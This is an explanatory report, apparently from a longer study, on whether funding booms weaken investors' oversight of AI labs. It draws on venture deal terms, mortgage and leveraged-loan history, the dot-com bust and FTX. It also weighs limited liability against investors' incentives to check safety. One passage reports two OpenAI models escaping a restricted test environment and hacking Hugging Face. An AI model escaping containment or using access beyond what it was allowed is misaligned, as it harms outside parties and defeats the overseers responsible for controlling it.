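Other law firms publish figures on the deals they handle. The longest recent series is in Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), which covers the 2021 boom and the slump that followed. The table shows the share of the firm's deals that included each term.

| Term | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
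| New investors get paid before earlier ones (Series B and later) | 24% | 30% | 26% | 29% | 21% | 16% |
| Investors get their money back and also share in the rest | 10% | 9% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Dividends build up every year | 5% | 6% | 3% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Investors can make the company buy back their shares | 10% | 8% | 5% | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Investors who stop funding the company lose rights (Series B and later) | 3% | 7% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

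The first row fits the bargaining argument best. New investors insisted on being paid first more often when money became scarce in 2022, and less often as it returned. Wilson Sonsini attributes the recent decline to companies regaining leverage. The other rows fit less well. Buy-back rights became rarer during the slump, when investors should have been able to demand them more often.

The pay-to-play provision in the last row became more common during a boom. Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) counts it as an investor protection and found it in a record 11.1% of deals. Williams describes it as a restriction on investors, since they must keep investing or lose their privileges. It protects investors who keep investing against those who stop. In 2025 it appeared in 42% of Wilson Sonsini's deals where the share price had fallen since the last round, and in 2% of those where it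 had risen. Its spread may therefore reflect struggling companies more than strong ones.

Valuations changed much more than any of these terms. Wilson Sonsini reported that the median valuation for companies raising a Series B, typically the second large venture round, was $70 million in 2023 and $290.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, although a few very large deals may have raised the later figure. Gunderson Dettmer (2026), another law firm, reported that median valuations rose at every stage in 2025.

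Founders also had little left to gain from the other financial terms. In 97.5% of the third-quarter deals that Cooley handled, investors were entitled to get back only their original investment, not a multiple of it, before the founders received anything. In 98.1%, investors who took that money back could not also share in what remained. Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026 Report* (2026), which uses Carta data, also found that terms favouring investors were rare. A founder who wants more than a high price and these standard terms may have to ask for control, which could explain why Goodwin sees governance terms changing at the top of the market.

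Standard contracts are another reason why terms change slowly. According to The Deal, a business publication, Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School studied almost 5,000 corporate charters that start-ups adopted in their first main venture round between 2004 and 2022. Fewer than 3% used the National Venture Capital Association's model forms at the start of the period, but those forms now dominate, though they leave room to customise important points. A standard form makes it easy to keep the usual protections in a boom, but someone has to propose and argue for an unusual right, such as a veto over releasing an AI model.

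These law firms' figures show that investors give up some financial protections when money is plentiful. They do not include board seats or investors' vetoes, so they cannot confirm or refute Goodwin's account of control.

### Would strong founders get control in any market?

Founder control in AI deals may have little to do with the boom. Founders who know their technology far better than any investor could be the right people to decide what the company does, and investors might accept that whether money was scarce or plentiful. Goodwin notes that Anthropic took roughly four years from its founding to reach $1 billion in annual revenue, while earlier successes such as Salesforce took at least seven. Few companies grow that fast, and those that do could probably ask for a lot of control even in an ordinary year.

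Some research suggests that contracts give investors power where they need it. *Covenants in Venture Capital Contracts* found that VCs had 1.6 more veto rights in contracts that promised investors larger fixed payments, because such payments make investors' interests differ more from the founders'. VCs also had 0.6 more in contracts that did not require a VC majority on the board, which suggests that investors substitute vetoes for board control. This is reassuring in an ordinary deal, but in the deals Goodwin describes, investors accept both weaker vetoes and less board control, so vetoes cannot make up for the missing board seats.

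Eldar (2023), in *Dual-Class IPOs Offer Solution to Unicorn Governance Failure*, defends founder control in companies that go public. Almost 30% of US companies that went public from 2017 to 2019 were dual-class, meaning that some of their shares carried extra votes, and founders controlled most of these companies. Critics worry that such founders will enrich themselves or pursue fanciful projects. Eldar replies that the critics overlook the other ways founders could organise their companies. For instance, a founder who could not keep control of a public company might keep it private, and outsiders often have less information about private companies.

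That figure comes from *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, by Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues, which is the best attempt to separate founders' own strength from the state of the market. They measured the gap between founders' share of the votes and their share of the company. A founder with 20% of the shares and 71% of the votes would have a gap of 51 percentage points. According to Free Writings (2021), a blog on securities law, they covered 5,760 companies that went public between 1994 and 2019, of which 614 had dual-class shares.

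The gap was wider when private capital was more plentiful. The comparison controls for industry, so the result comes from changes in funding over time, not from technology founders always having more control. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021), abundant funding predicted dual-class control by founders but not by other kinds of owner. If investors had come to like dual-class shares, dual-class control by other owners should have become more common too. Founders with more bargaining power were also less likely to accept a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time or event.

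These results count against the claim that strong founders would get the same control in any market, but they do not show that the control was harmful. If the indirect effect theory is right, founder control could be the better arrangement in a boom but not in a slump. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that founders gained control because new technology reduced how much outside money companies needed. That explanation fits software start-ups much better than AI labs, which need enormous sums to train their models. This need should give the labs' investors more bargaining power, even in a boom.

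Comparing companies only when they go public also leaves out the private rounds, including deals that fell through because a founder asked for too much. Williams measures the total amount of money in the market, which does not depend on how good any one founder is. This also separates market conditions from founder quality reasonably well, but the data include almost no control rights. Goodwin describes the control rights but has no quieter period to compare them with. In AI, the strongest companies and the largest supply of capital arrived at the same time, and no study has yet compared similar AI founders who raised money under different market conditions.

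### Why not simply pay more?

Lerner and Nanda (2020), in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, argue that venture capitalists have relaxed their traditional emphasis on governance. VCs used to demand strict terms and often replaced a company's managers, but over the 2010s, founder-friendly terms displaced many of these provisions. Lerner and Nanda think competition between investors may be part of the explanation. However, they point out that if close oversight makes companies more valuable, investors should compete by offering higher prices and keep their oversight. They ask whether founders underestimate how much they need oversight.

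Another possible answer, which Williams takes from Choi and Triantis, is that founders with a high valuation may be more willing to trade some of it for better terms. A founder whose shares are worth $1 billion may care less about another $50 million than about being impossible to fire. Investors also want the founder-friendly reputation that Aran and Packin describe. They have to pay a higher price immediately, whereas giving up a veto doesn't affect them until they would have used it.

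Lerner and Nanda also suggest causes that would outlast a boom. Starting a software company has become so cheap that some investors put small sums into many start-ups and do little to oversee any of them. Companies stay private for longer, so the same partner may have to sit on more boards at once. Much of the money for older start-ups now comes from mutual funds, hedge funds and other investors who usually buy public shares. By one estimate they cite, these investors supplied more than three-quarters of late-stage venture funding between 2014 and 2016. Their managers may hold shares in hundreds of companies and have little experience of supervising them. Mutual funds in particular care more about being able to sell their shares than about governing the company.

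Lerner and Nanda cite as warnings the departures of Travis Kalanick from Uber, Elizabeth Holmes from Theranos and Adam Neumann from WeWork, whose companies had raised huge sums with little formal oversight. Founder control is therefore not absolute, but all three left after the damage had become public. An investor worried about a dangerous AI model would need to be able to act before then.

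## What happened to investor oversight in earlier booms?

In earlier booms, investors and lenders relaxed their checks while money was plentiful, and usually tightened them only once losses mounted or money ran short. The evidence comes from US mortgages in the 2000s, loans to heavily indebted companies, the dot-com years, and the venture boom of 2021, which ended with the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX. It concerns finance in general, and none of it measures safety diligence. The mortgage evidence is the strongest because US lenders must report the applications they reject as well as the loans they make.

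### Mortgages in the 2000s

Subprime mortgages are loans to borrowers with weak credit histories. Annual subprime lending in the US almost tripled in dollar value between 2000 and 2006, and its share of new mortgages rose from 9% to 20%. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) used more than 50 million mortgage applications from 387 metropolitan areas to test whether lenders became less careful where the market grew fastest. It looked mainly at the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders refused, and also at the size of loans relative to borrowers' incomes.

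Their main equation compares each area with itself over time:

denial rate = area effect + year effect + local conditions + β × log(number of applications)

The area effect removes permanent differences between places, and the year effect removes national changes, such as those in interest rates. Local conditions include incomes, unemployment, house prices and the number of competing lenders. If lenders had kept the same standards throughout, β should have been zero. A negative β means they refused a smaller share of applicants when more people applied.

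Among subprime lenders, a rise of one standard deviation in applications was associated with a denial rate four percentage points lower, which is half of the rate's standard deviation. A similar rise in the number of competing lenders was associated with a fall of three points. Late payments later rose more sharply in areas where applications had grown faster. Among prime lenders, which lend to borrowers with good credit histories, the denial rate rose slightly as applications grew, but this result was no longer statistically significant once Dell'Ariccia and colleagues allowed for changes in who was applying.

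The mix of applicants could have changed in the subprime market too. To check, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues modeled lenders' decisions on nearly five million applications in 2000, used the model to predict later denials, and studied the difference between predicted and actual denials. The results were much the same. The researchers had no credit scores, though, so they may have missed some of the change in applicants. The published version of *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (2012) also reports that lenders in fast-growing areas gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the applicant's income.

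In earlier theoretical work, Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez had proposed an explanation for why lenders check less when more people apply. When a stranger asks for a loan, a bank has to worry that another bank, which knows them, has already said no. If 100 strangers apply and other banks have rejected 50 of them, careful checking is worth the cost. If a boom adds 300 first-time borrowers, the rejected applicants are only 50 out of 400, and the bank may do better by lending to everyone. In the model, this is the best outcome for banks and borrowers together, but it leaves the banks with weaker loans and makes a crisis more likely.

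That reasoning fits AI labs badly, since most of the money goes to a few well-known companies. A second finding fits better. As new subprime lenders entered an area, the lenders already there rejected fewer applicants. The new lenders could borrow at slightly lower rates (2.7% against 2.9%), and Dell'Ariccia and colleagues think the existing lenders had to lower their standards to compete. A venture firm is in a similar position when it competes with a large technology company or a sovereign fund for a place in a lab's funding round.

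Lenders also had less reason to check borrowers whose loans they could sell. In securitization, a financial firm bundles loans and sells investors claims on the payments. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) looked at borrowers with credit scores close to 620, because investors in bundled loans were wary of scores below that number. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost identical to one with 619, but lenders could sell the first borrower's loan more easily.

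Keys and colleagues studied more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, where the borrower supplies little proof of income and the lender's own enquiries matter most, more than twice as many were securitized just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been slightly safer, but they defaulted within two years 10% to 25% more often. The average default rate was 5%, so the increase was roughly half to one percentage point. They conclude that lenders had screened these borrowers less carefully.

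Bubb and Kaufman (2011) argue that neither the institutional nor the quantitative evidence supports the idea that loan buyers created the 620 threshold. Their objection is serious because, if lenders themselves looked harder at anyone below 620, defaults would jump at that score even if selling loans had no effect on screening. Keys and colleagues replied that their critics had mixed loans sold to private firms with loans sold to the government-sponsored mortgage companies. Later, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data on both securitized loans and loans that banks kept, and again found an effect on low-documentation subprime loans. The dispute has little bearing on the study by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, which found lower standards in fast-growing areas after controlling for securitization.

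Lenders failed, investors lost money on the bundled loans, and many borrowers lost their homes. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 941 required firms that securitize loans to keep part of the credit risk, generally 5%, so that they would also lose money if the loans were bad. Regulators later exempted mortgages that met certain standards.

### Covenant-light loans

A leveraged loan goes to a company with low credit quality, often one that already has a lot of debt. The contract contains covenants, which are conditions on the borrower's behaviour and finances. In *Covenant-Light Contracts and Creditor Coordination*, Becker and Ivashina (2016) explain that "covenant-light" loans, despite the name, have about as many covenants as other leveraged loans, but weaker enforcement.

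A covenant might limit a company's debt to five times its annual earnings. A company that owes $500 million and earns $125 million is at four times, but if its earnings fall to $80 million, it is above six. Under a traditional loan, the company has to meet the limit every quarter, so it would now be in default and the lenders could demand their money. In practice they usually renegotiate, and the default gives them more bargaining power. Under a covenant-light loan, the limit applies only when the company takes some new step, such as borrowing more, selling assets or merging. The same fall in earnings would not cause a default, so the lenders would have neither the early warning nor the extra bargaining power.

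Covenant-light loans made up 25% of new leveraged lending at the peak in 2007. They vanished in 2008, reappeared in 2009, and by the end of 2012 had passed their earlier peak. In 2015 they were 70% of the market.

Becker and Ivashina attribute this loss of investor control during a boom mostly to a change in who the investors were. A single bank can renegotiate with a borrower much more easily than hundreds of funds can, and many of those funds know little about each company. They cite a Fidelity bond fund that held 2,453 bonds and was run by a team of four. Traditional lenders such as banks now fund only about 10% to 15% of leveraged loans, and most of the rest comes from mutual funds, hedge funds and vehicles that pool loans and sell claims on them. These investors benefit less from a quarterly test that forces everyone to renegotiate.

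One study of US loans from 2001 to 2014 tested whether borrowers drove the spread of covenant-light loans by asking for looser terms. If they had, the extra interest they paid for those terms should have risen as the loans spread, but it fell. The volume of covenant-light loans closely followed the money flowing into loan funds, and was only weakly and inconsistently linked to general measures of an overheated market. Among loans made at the same time, when these funds' stake in a loan was five percentage points larger, the loan was about three percentage points more likely to be covenant-light, an increase equal to half the average probability.

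Becker and Ivashina do not rule out overheating, and the two explanations differ little for the purpose of judging booms. Money poured in through investors who were poorly placed to supervise, and supervision weakened. Lerner and Nanda describe a similar change in late-stage venture capital. Becker and Ivashina also discuss another reason, suggested by the economist Jeremy Stein, which is that the figures used to judge a fund manager include the fund's interest income but not its control rights. A manager can therefore give up control rights to earn more interest. Safety terms at an AI lab would not show up in a fund's results either.

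Lenders have recovered less on loans with weaker terms. From 2023 to mid-2025 they recovered 57% of their money on covenant-light loans that went wrong and 66% on loans with regular covenant tests, according to Moody's figures in InvestmentNews' *Private equity leans on weaker credit safeguards, Moody’s says* (2025). Only seven of these loans had strong covenants, so the gap for those years is rough, but the long-term averages of 64% and 75% show a similar gap. Moody's analysts say that weak covenants let a struggling company put off bankruptcy, often until it has lost much more of its value.

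In 2013, US regulators tried to restore the checks with guidance that covered banks but not other lenders. Elliot Ganz of the Loan Syndications and Trading Association told SFNet, a lenders' trade group, that regulators had concluded after the financial crisis that banks were not assessing risk properly. Abuzov, Herpfer and Steri (2023), in *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?*, studied the effects of restricting banks' ability to offer covenant-light loans. Borrowers could accept stricter terms and lower interest from a bank, or looser terms and higher interest elsewhere. Financially weaker companies, which most needed watching, moved to lenders the rules didn't cover or left the market.

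The OCC, which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew the guidance on December 5, 2025 (OCC, 2025). They called it overly restrictive and said it had pushed this lending beyond the reach of regulators. They kept the principle that a bank buying part of another lender's loan should first make its own "thorough independent evaluation", as if it were making the loan itself. Venture firms have no such instruction when they follow a respected lead investor into a round.

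Competition has continued to loosen loan terms. Bloomberg Law's *Dealmaking Competition Erodes Junk Loans’ Last Line of Defense* (2026) reports a Moody's analysis of more than a hundred leveraged loans from 2024 and 2025, which found that covenants were sometimes becoming permissive even on revolving credit lines, where regular tests had survived. Losses then rose, and Fitch put the default rate on US private credit at a record 6% in April 2026, according to Barnes (2026), in *Defaults creep higher in leveraged credit markets*. Lenders won changes to important covenant terms in 54% of the deals tracked in the first quarter of 2026 and 63% in the second, according to Octus' *US Leveraged Loans Pushback Debut Tracker* (2026). The changes mostly limited new borrowing and the movement of value out of the company. This is the tracker's first edition, so there is no earlier year to compare. Still,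 lenders seem to be pushing back without any regulator telling them to.

### The dot-com years

The best-known study of venture capital in booms, Gompers and Lerner's *Money chasing deals?* (2000), found that money flowing into venture funds raised the valuations of the companies those funds backed. Janeway and colleagues, reviewing the study, put the effect at 7% to 20% for each doubling of inflows, across more than 4,000 ventures from 1987 to 1995. The effect was largest in the states with the most venture activity. Higher valuations did not seem to predict which companies would succeed, which suggests that extra money rather than better prospects had pushed valuations up.

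The data end in 1995, just before the dot-com boom, and high prices do not in themselves show that investors checked less carefully. *Short-Term America Revisited?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003) is a better source on oversight. Venture firms normally pay in stages, so a company must show what it did with the last instalment before it gets more. According to the paper, fast-growing venture firms had more money to invest but hardly any more partners to invest it. They made larger initial investments, which weakened their power to stop funding a company that was going wrong. They also shared deals with other firms less often, and so lost a second opinion. The paper describes these changes but does not quantify them.

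Investors' funding choices were easier to see. Internet companies took 39% of venture money in 1999 and telecommunications took 17%. Investors funded nine competing online pet-food suppliers while neglecting energy technology and advanced materials. Venture firms had similarly backed 19 disk-drive makers in the early 1980s. The average public disk-drive company lost 68% of its value between October 1983 and December 1984.

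Gompers and Lerner also used patents in 20 manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992 to estimate how much more innovation a dollar of venture capital produced than a dollar of corporate research. The multiple was 13.57 in normal times and 11.53 in the most overheated periods, about 15% lower. They defined "overheated" as the top 1% of industry-years, and 20 industries over 28 years give at most 560 of those, so the comparison rests on about six cases, none from the dot-com boom. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's finding that companies funded in hot markets patent more does not contradict this, because a company can produce more patents in total but fewer per dollar.

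Some of the losses fell on people other than those who had skipped the checks. Janeway and colleagues cite research by Ofek and Richardson showing that venture funds paid out less than $4 billion to their investors and managers in the third quarter of 1999 and more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2000. Technology share prices peaked that spring, so many early backers had sold their shares, or handed them over to investors who could sell them, before the public shareholders who bought them lost their money. Venture firms with heavy losses in information technology also became more likely to stop funding start-ups in unrelated fields such as biotechnology. Pastor and Veronesi have shown, though, that share prices can soar and collapse around a new technology even when every investor is rational.

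After the dot-com crash, venture investment more than halved within a few quarters, and investors who still had money could be choosier. The main legal response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and created a board to inspect auditors. It applied mainly to public companies and did not change how venture firms examined private start-ups.

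### The 2021 boom and FTX

FTX, once the world's third-largest crypto exchange, raised over $2 billion from investors including Sequoia, SoftBank, Tiger Global, BlackRock and Temasek, the Singapore state investment company. When Theranos, an earlier medical start-up, turned out to be a fraud, Silicon Valley investors could say that nearly all its money had come from outsiders, but they had backed FTX themselves.

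Aran and Packin list warning signs at FTX that investors seem to have overlooked. The company lacked proper accounts and records and had poor controls over customers' money. Its financial officers were inexperienced, and former team members had already raised concerns about how it handled funds. It also had an obvious conflict of interest with Alameda Research, a trading firm, because Sam Bankman-Fried had founded both companies. John Ray, who took over as chief executive in the bankruptcy, called FTX the worst case of his 40-year career.

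After FTX collapsed, Sequoia said the company had misled it and promised to improve its due diligence. Temasek said its checks had taken about eight months and had included audited accounts that showed a profit. These statements may be true, since fraud can defeat a careful investor, but an investor could have asked who ran the finance department or called former employees without uncovering any secret. Temasek's account also complicates Fu and Taylor's phone data, which count only hours, because eight months of checks did not uncover the fraud. An investor could likewise spend months on an AI lab's revenue and computing contracts and learn nothing about its tests for dangerous capabilities.

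The investors lost their stakes, customers lost access to their money, and staff lost their jobs. Aran and Packin argue that employees and customers are especially exposed because they take a famous investor's name as proof that somebody has checked the company. Plaintiffs in a class action filed in February 2023 went further and accused Sequoia, Thoma Bravo and Paradigm of lending FTX credibility while either failing to investigate it or ignoring the warning signs.

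Regulators responded with questions and warnings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked FTX's investors whether they had due diligence procedures and followed them, and it listed due diligence among its 2024 priorities for examining fund managers. A senior Justice Department official said that year that the department "will not hesitate" to pursue investors who ignore red flags in fields such as health care. Aran and Packin note on CLS Blue Sky Blog that such efforts are selective and mostly come after the fact. They may also fade, because priorities change with administrations and a 2024 Supreme Court decision left agencies less confident about imposing new standards.

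The FTX scandal may not have done much to restore diligence. Diligence hours in the phone data had already recovered before FTX collapsed in November 2022, probably because investors had fewer deals and more time. If so, diligence could weaken again as soon as funding returned.

### When outsiders bear the loss

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias of the nineteenth century. Its purpose was to tell investors what could go wrong for them. After the crash of 1929, the US Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which made companies register share offerings and provide a prospectus.

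Chakravorti argues that these rules are limited because they protect only investors. About 30% of Anthropic's prospectus concerns risks, including catastrophic misuse, rogue agents and lost jobs, but it treats them as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms, so he has an interest in the idea, but it is hard to dispute his point that a prospectus is meant to protect investors.

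The comparison with AI labs weakens at the same point. In each of the four episodes, investors lost money, which gave them a reason to demand better terms. A safety failure at an AI lab could mostly harm people who never invested in it. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would suffer first, and the lab's revenue might hardly change. Investors would then have less reason to tighten their checks, and the correction that followed earlier booms might be weak or absent. This is an inference from financial history, since nobody has observed how investors behave after a major safety failure at an AI lab.

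Lenders also had many small losses to learn from. Moody's can compare recoveries on covenant-light loans with those on other loans because dozens of borrowers fail. If severe AI accidents are rare, investors may have no similar record of losses before the first one.

The best argument against this inference is that the earlier episodes also harmed outsiders, and lawmakers acted without waiting for investors to ask for help. Dodd-Frank also made lenders check that borrowers could repay, which protected homeowners as well as the buyers of bundled loans. A disaster that killed people would produce far more political pressure than bad mortgages did. It would probably also cost the lab's owners money, through lawsuits, lost customers or a government order to stop selling the model. Shareholders in a company worth more than $1 trillion have a lot to lose, and they might respond as quickly as lenders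 did in 2008.

This argument is persuasive for an accident that everyone can see and trace to one lab. It is less persuasive for harm that builds up slowly or that several companies' models could have caused, because courts and customers would not know whom to blame. Early investors may also have sold by then, as many dot-com backers had. Even large losses that fell directly on investors did not change lending for long. Covenant-light loans were back within about a year of the financial crisis, and the guidance regulators wrote in response lasted twelve years.

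## Do investors have a reason to check AI safety at all?

Investors have good reason to check for dangers that would cost an AI lab money, but much less reason to check for dangers that would mostly hurt other people. This matters because a funding boom can only weaken checks that investors would otherwise make. The reasoning comes mostly from general economics. The evidence on what investors ask is about AI companies, but mostly start-ups that build products on someone else's model, not the labs themselves.

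### A loss capped at the stake

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt, and the victims usually cannot claim the rest from its owners. This rule, limited liability, lets people invest in companies that others run without risking their other assets. It also means that part of the cost of a very large harm falls on people outside the deal, even if a court holds the company fully responsible. That part is an externality, so the price of the deal does not reflect it.

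Suppose an AI lab is worth $400 billion and an investor owns 2% of it, or $8 billion. The lab could release a new model before finishing its safety tests. This would add 5% to the lab's value but carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of harm and wipes out the lab. The investor expects to gain $400 million (2% of $20 billion) and lose $80 million (1% of $8 billion), so they favour the release. The expected harm to everyone is $50 billion, which is 625 times the investor's expected loss.

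The release looks profitable to any shareholder if the chance of the accident is below about 5%. If the lab's $20 billion gain were the only benefit, the release would be worth the risk to society only if that chance were below 0.4%. Between those figures, even a careful shareholder who knew the exact risk would want the release. A higher valuation would not lower the 5% threshold, because the shareholder's gain and loss would grow together.

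A release can also benefit people who own no shares in the lab. If customers and the wider economy gained another $30 billion, the total gain would equal the expected harm. The investor counts neither these benefits nor the harm, so investors could also be too cautious about a product that helps many people but earns little.

Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, responds to a similar example from the AI policy writer Dean Ball, in which someone uses a lab's model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Baker assumes that damages above $400 billion would bankrupt the company and gives the attack a 1 in 10,000 chance. Preventing it is worth $500 million to society but only $40 million to the company. The gap in spending is smaller, because the first dollars spent on safety probably reduce the risk most. On that assumption, the company would choose to spend $13.3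 million, while $35.2 million would be best for society. A company that bears 8% of the harm would spend 38% of the ideal amount, but the remaining risk would be about 12 times as high as with the ideal budget.

The cap matters only when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If a court held a $400 billion lab liable for an accident, its shareholders could bear the full cost of an accident on Katrina's scale, but at most 2.5% of the cost of one on the pandemic's scale. Shareholders' incentives to check safety are therefore weakest for the worst accidents.

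The best evidence that owners respond to limited liability comes from industrial pollution. In the *Bestfoods* case, the US Supreme Court narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site. Courts in some regions had previously made parents pay more often. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares factories in those regions with factories where the narrower rule already applied. Factories whose parents gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. Their output did not rise, but they made 15% to 17% fewer production changes that reduce pollution. The increase in pollution was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts.

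According to the Strategic Management Society, another study found that each extra layer in a company's structure was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, though companies with many layers may also differ in other ways. Akey and Appel's result is more convincing because a court decision caused the change in liability. But a parent company has far more control over its subsidiary than a 2% shareholder has over an AI lab, so an investor may have the same motive but less influence.

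### Investors who own a part of everything

An investor who also bore 1% of all harm beyond the lab's own value would instead oppose the release. That harm would be $4.6 trillion, so a 1% chance of losing the investor's $46 billion share would add $460 million to the expected loss. The total expected loss would be $540 million, against an expected gain of $400 million. The decision changes when the investor's share of the outside harm passes about 0.7%.

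Some real investors come close to this position. *Universal Owners*, by Universal Asset Owners, uses the term "universal owners" for investors so large and diversified that they effectively own a slice of the whole economy. They cannot escape an economy-wide disaster by choosing different shares. Large pension funds and index funds are the obvious examples.

Even these investors count only the harm that reduces the value of what they own. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the lab and 1% of every other listed company. It expects to gain $200 million from the release and lose $40 million on its stake in the lab. It would oppose the release only if more than about 35% of the outside harm fell on the other companies. An accident that mainly damaged people's health might not reach that share.

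Diversified owners also have limited power. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, the most popular proposal on AI governance got about 27% of the votes, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026). Mark Zuckerberg's super-voting shares give him most of the votes at Meta, so a proposal can fail even if most other shareholders vote for it. Universal Asset Owners also cites the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, who argue that the largest diversified owners have reasons to supervise companies too little and defer to managers. A fund manager pays for the supervision, but most of the benefit goes to the fund's clients and to rival funds that own the same shares.

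In venture capital, the diversified owners are often the limited partners. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of the American and European limited partners surveyed saw the externalities of data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI* similarly reports that three in four worried about systemic risks across their funds. But VCs decide which labs to fund and on what terms. They earn a share of the fund's profits and lose nothing if an accident damages a pension fund's other holdings, so a limited partner's concern affects a deal only if the limited partner makes the VC act on it.

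### Where profit and safety overlap

Customers give labs the most direct commercial reason to make their models safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) summarises the economics of product safety: companies invest in safety because customers want it, but invest too little if customers cannot tell how safe a product is. Safety failures can also hurt people who never bought the product.

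*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies using it for customer chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking costs the agency money. More safety training reduces such errors, though each extra batch of data helps less than the last. Agencies with fewer errors have lower costs and can take business from their rivals, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits.

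The AI company may spend too little on safety, because it earns only the fee it can negotiate with each agency. If making the model safer were worth $10 million to the agencies but the AI company could raise its fees by only $5 million, it would not spend $6 million on the improvement. Tsoy's model covers small, frequent errors and excludes catastrophic risk, so it supports the view that markets reward reliability but can't show that they reward preventing rare disasters.

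Lawsuits and regulation can make a lab pay for harm to people who are not its customers. Fines under the European Union's AI Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, as the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024) notes. But someone has to trace the harm to the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Its example is AI-generated intimate images made without the subject's consent, where the psychological and social harm falls on the victims.

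A lab with a bad reputation may also lose customers. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests that labs could have a stronger incentive to be safe than short-term competition implies, because releasing a risky model damages trust. It also notes that no studies directly examine safety investment in the AI market. The World Economic Forum cites a Boston Consulting Group finding of nearly 30% fewer AI failures among companies that prioritised responsibility as they expanded their use of AI, and a Bain finding that companies with a comprehensive, responsible approach earned twice as much profit from AI. Both firms sell advice to companies, and well-managed companies may be better at both safety and making money.

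The interests of investors and the public overlap most on security, since the theft of a lab's model weights would threaten both. Weak security around a lab's tests can also hurt outsiders. Angelo Calvello, a pension fund trustee, wrote in Institutional Investor that two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

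Even that incident may not have cost OpenAI's investors much. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar*, reported that alarm about AI hacking helped sales of cyber-defence tools, which OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell. OpenAI's valuation was also higher in November than in March. The hack may still have done damage, since the company had sought an even higher figure and might have got it without the hack.

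### The case that investors do care

Investors in a lab have a lot to lose, so they have a reason to check even if they would accept a 1% risk. In the example, suppose the investor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is much more dangerous than it looks, with a 9% risk of the accident, and a 90% chance that the risk is only 0.1%. The average risk is still about 1%, so the investor would back the release if there were no further checks. In the dangerous case, though, the release would cost the investor an expected $720 million for a gain of $400 million. A test that revealed the danger would save $320 million, and since this would happen one time in ten, the test would be worth about $32 million. A few weeks of expert work would probably cost much less.

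An investor in one AI lab may also hold shares in other AI companies, and a serious accident at one lab could lead governments to restrict them all. Limited liability caps investors' financial losses, but it does not protect their health or their families from an accident. An investor who believed that AI could cause a catastrophe would therefore have a strong personal reason to ask about safety.

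These arguments show that a rational investor should want to know about severe dangers, but they give less reason to expect investors to act for everyone's benefit. The test in the example would stop only the releases that are bad for shareholders, and an investor who found a 3% risk would still back the release. An investor with no vote could respond to the result by selling their shares, which would protect nobody else. Personal fear may not change an investor's decision either, because in a boom they can expect someone else to fund the lab if they refuse.

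Competition between labs further weakens investors' incentive to check safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI companies probably see falling behind competitors as a greater threat to their survival than a rare and uncertain liability. Shareholders would share that fear, since a lab that loses its lead also loses value. Some labs' founders seem to have doubted that the profit motive would be enough to ensure safety. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Law Review article, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusual discretion to counterbalance the pressure to maximise profit.

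Investors could even see a safety commitment as a drawback. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June 2026 that some might value Anthropic's shares less because the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit. Any such discount was too small to keep the shares from selling above their target range in November.

### What investors' checklists cover

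Judging by published checklists, investors seem to look mainly for risks that could cost them money. *Optimizing AI Investments* (Dorment, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) describes the main questions that lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher raise for investors in AI companies. The questions cover the company's right to use its training data, ownership of its product, rights to the model's inputs and outputs, personal data, regulation, and internal rules on the use of AI. None concerns catastrophic risk. But lawyers naturally concentrate on legal problems, and investors may get technical advice elsewhere.

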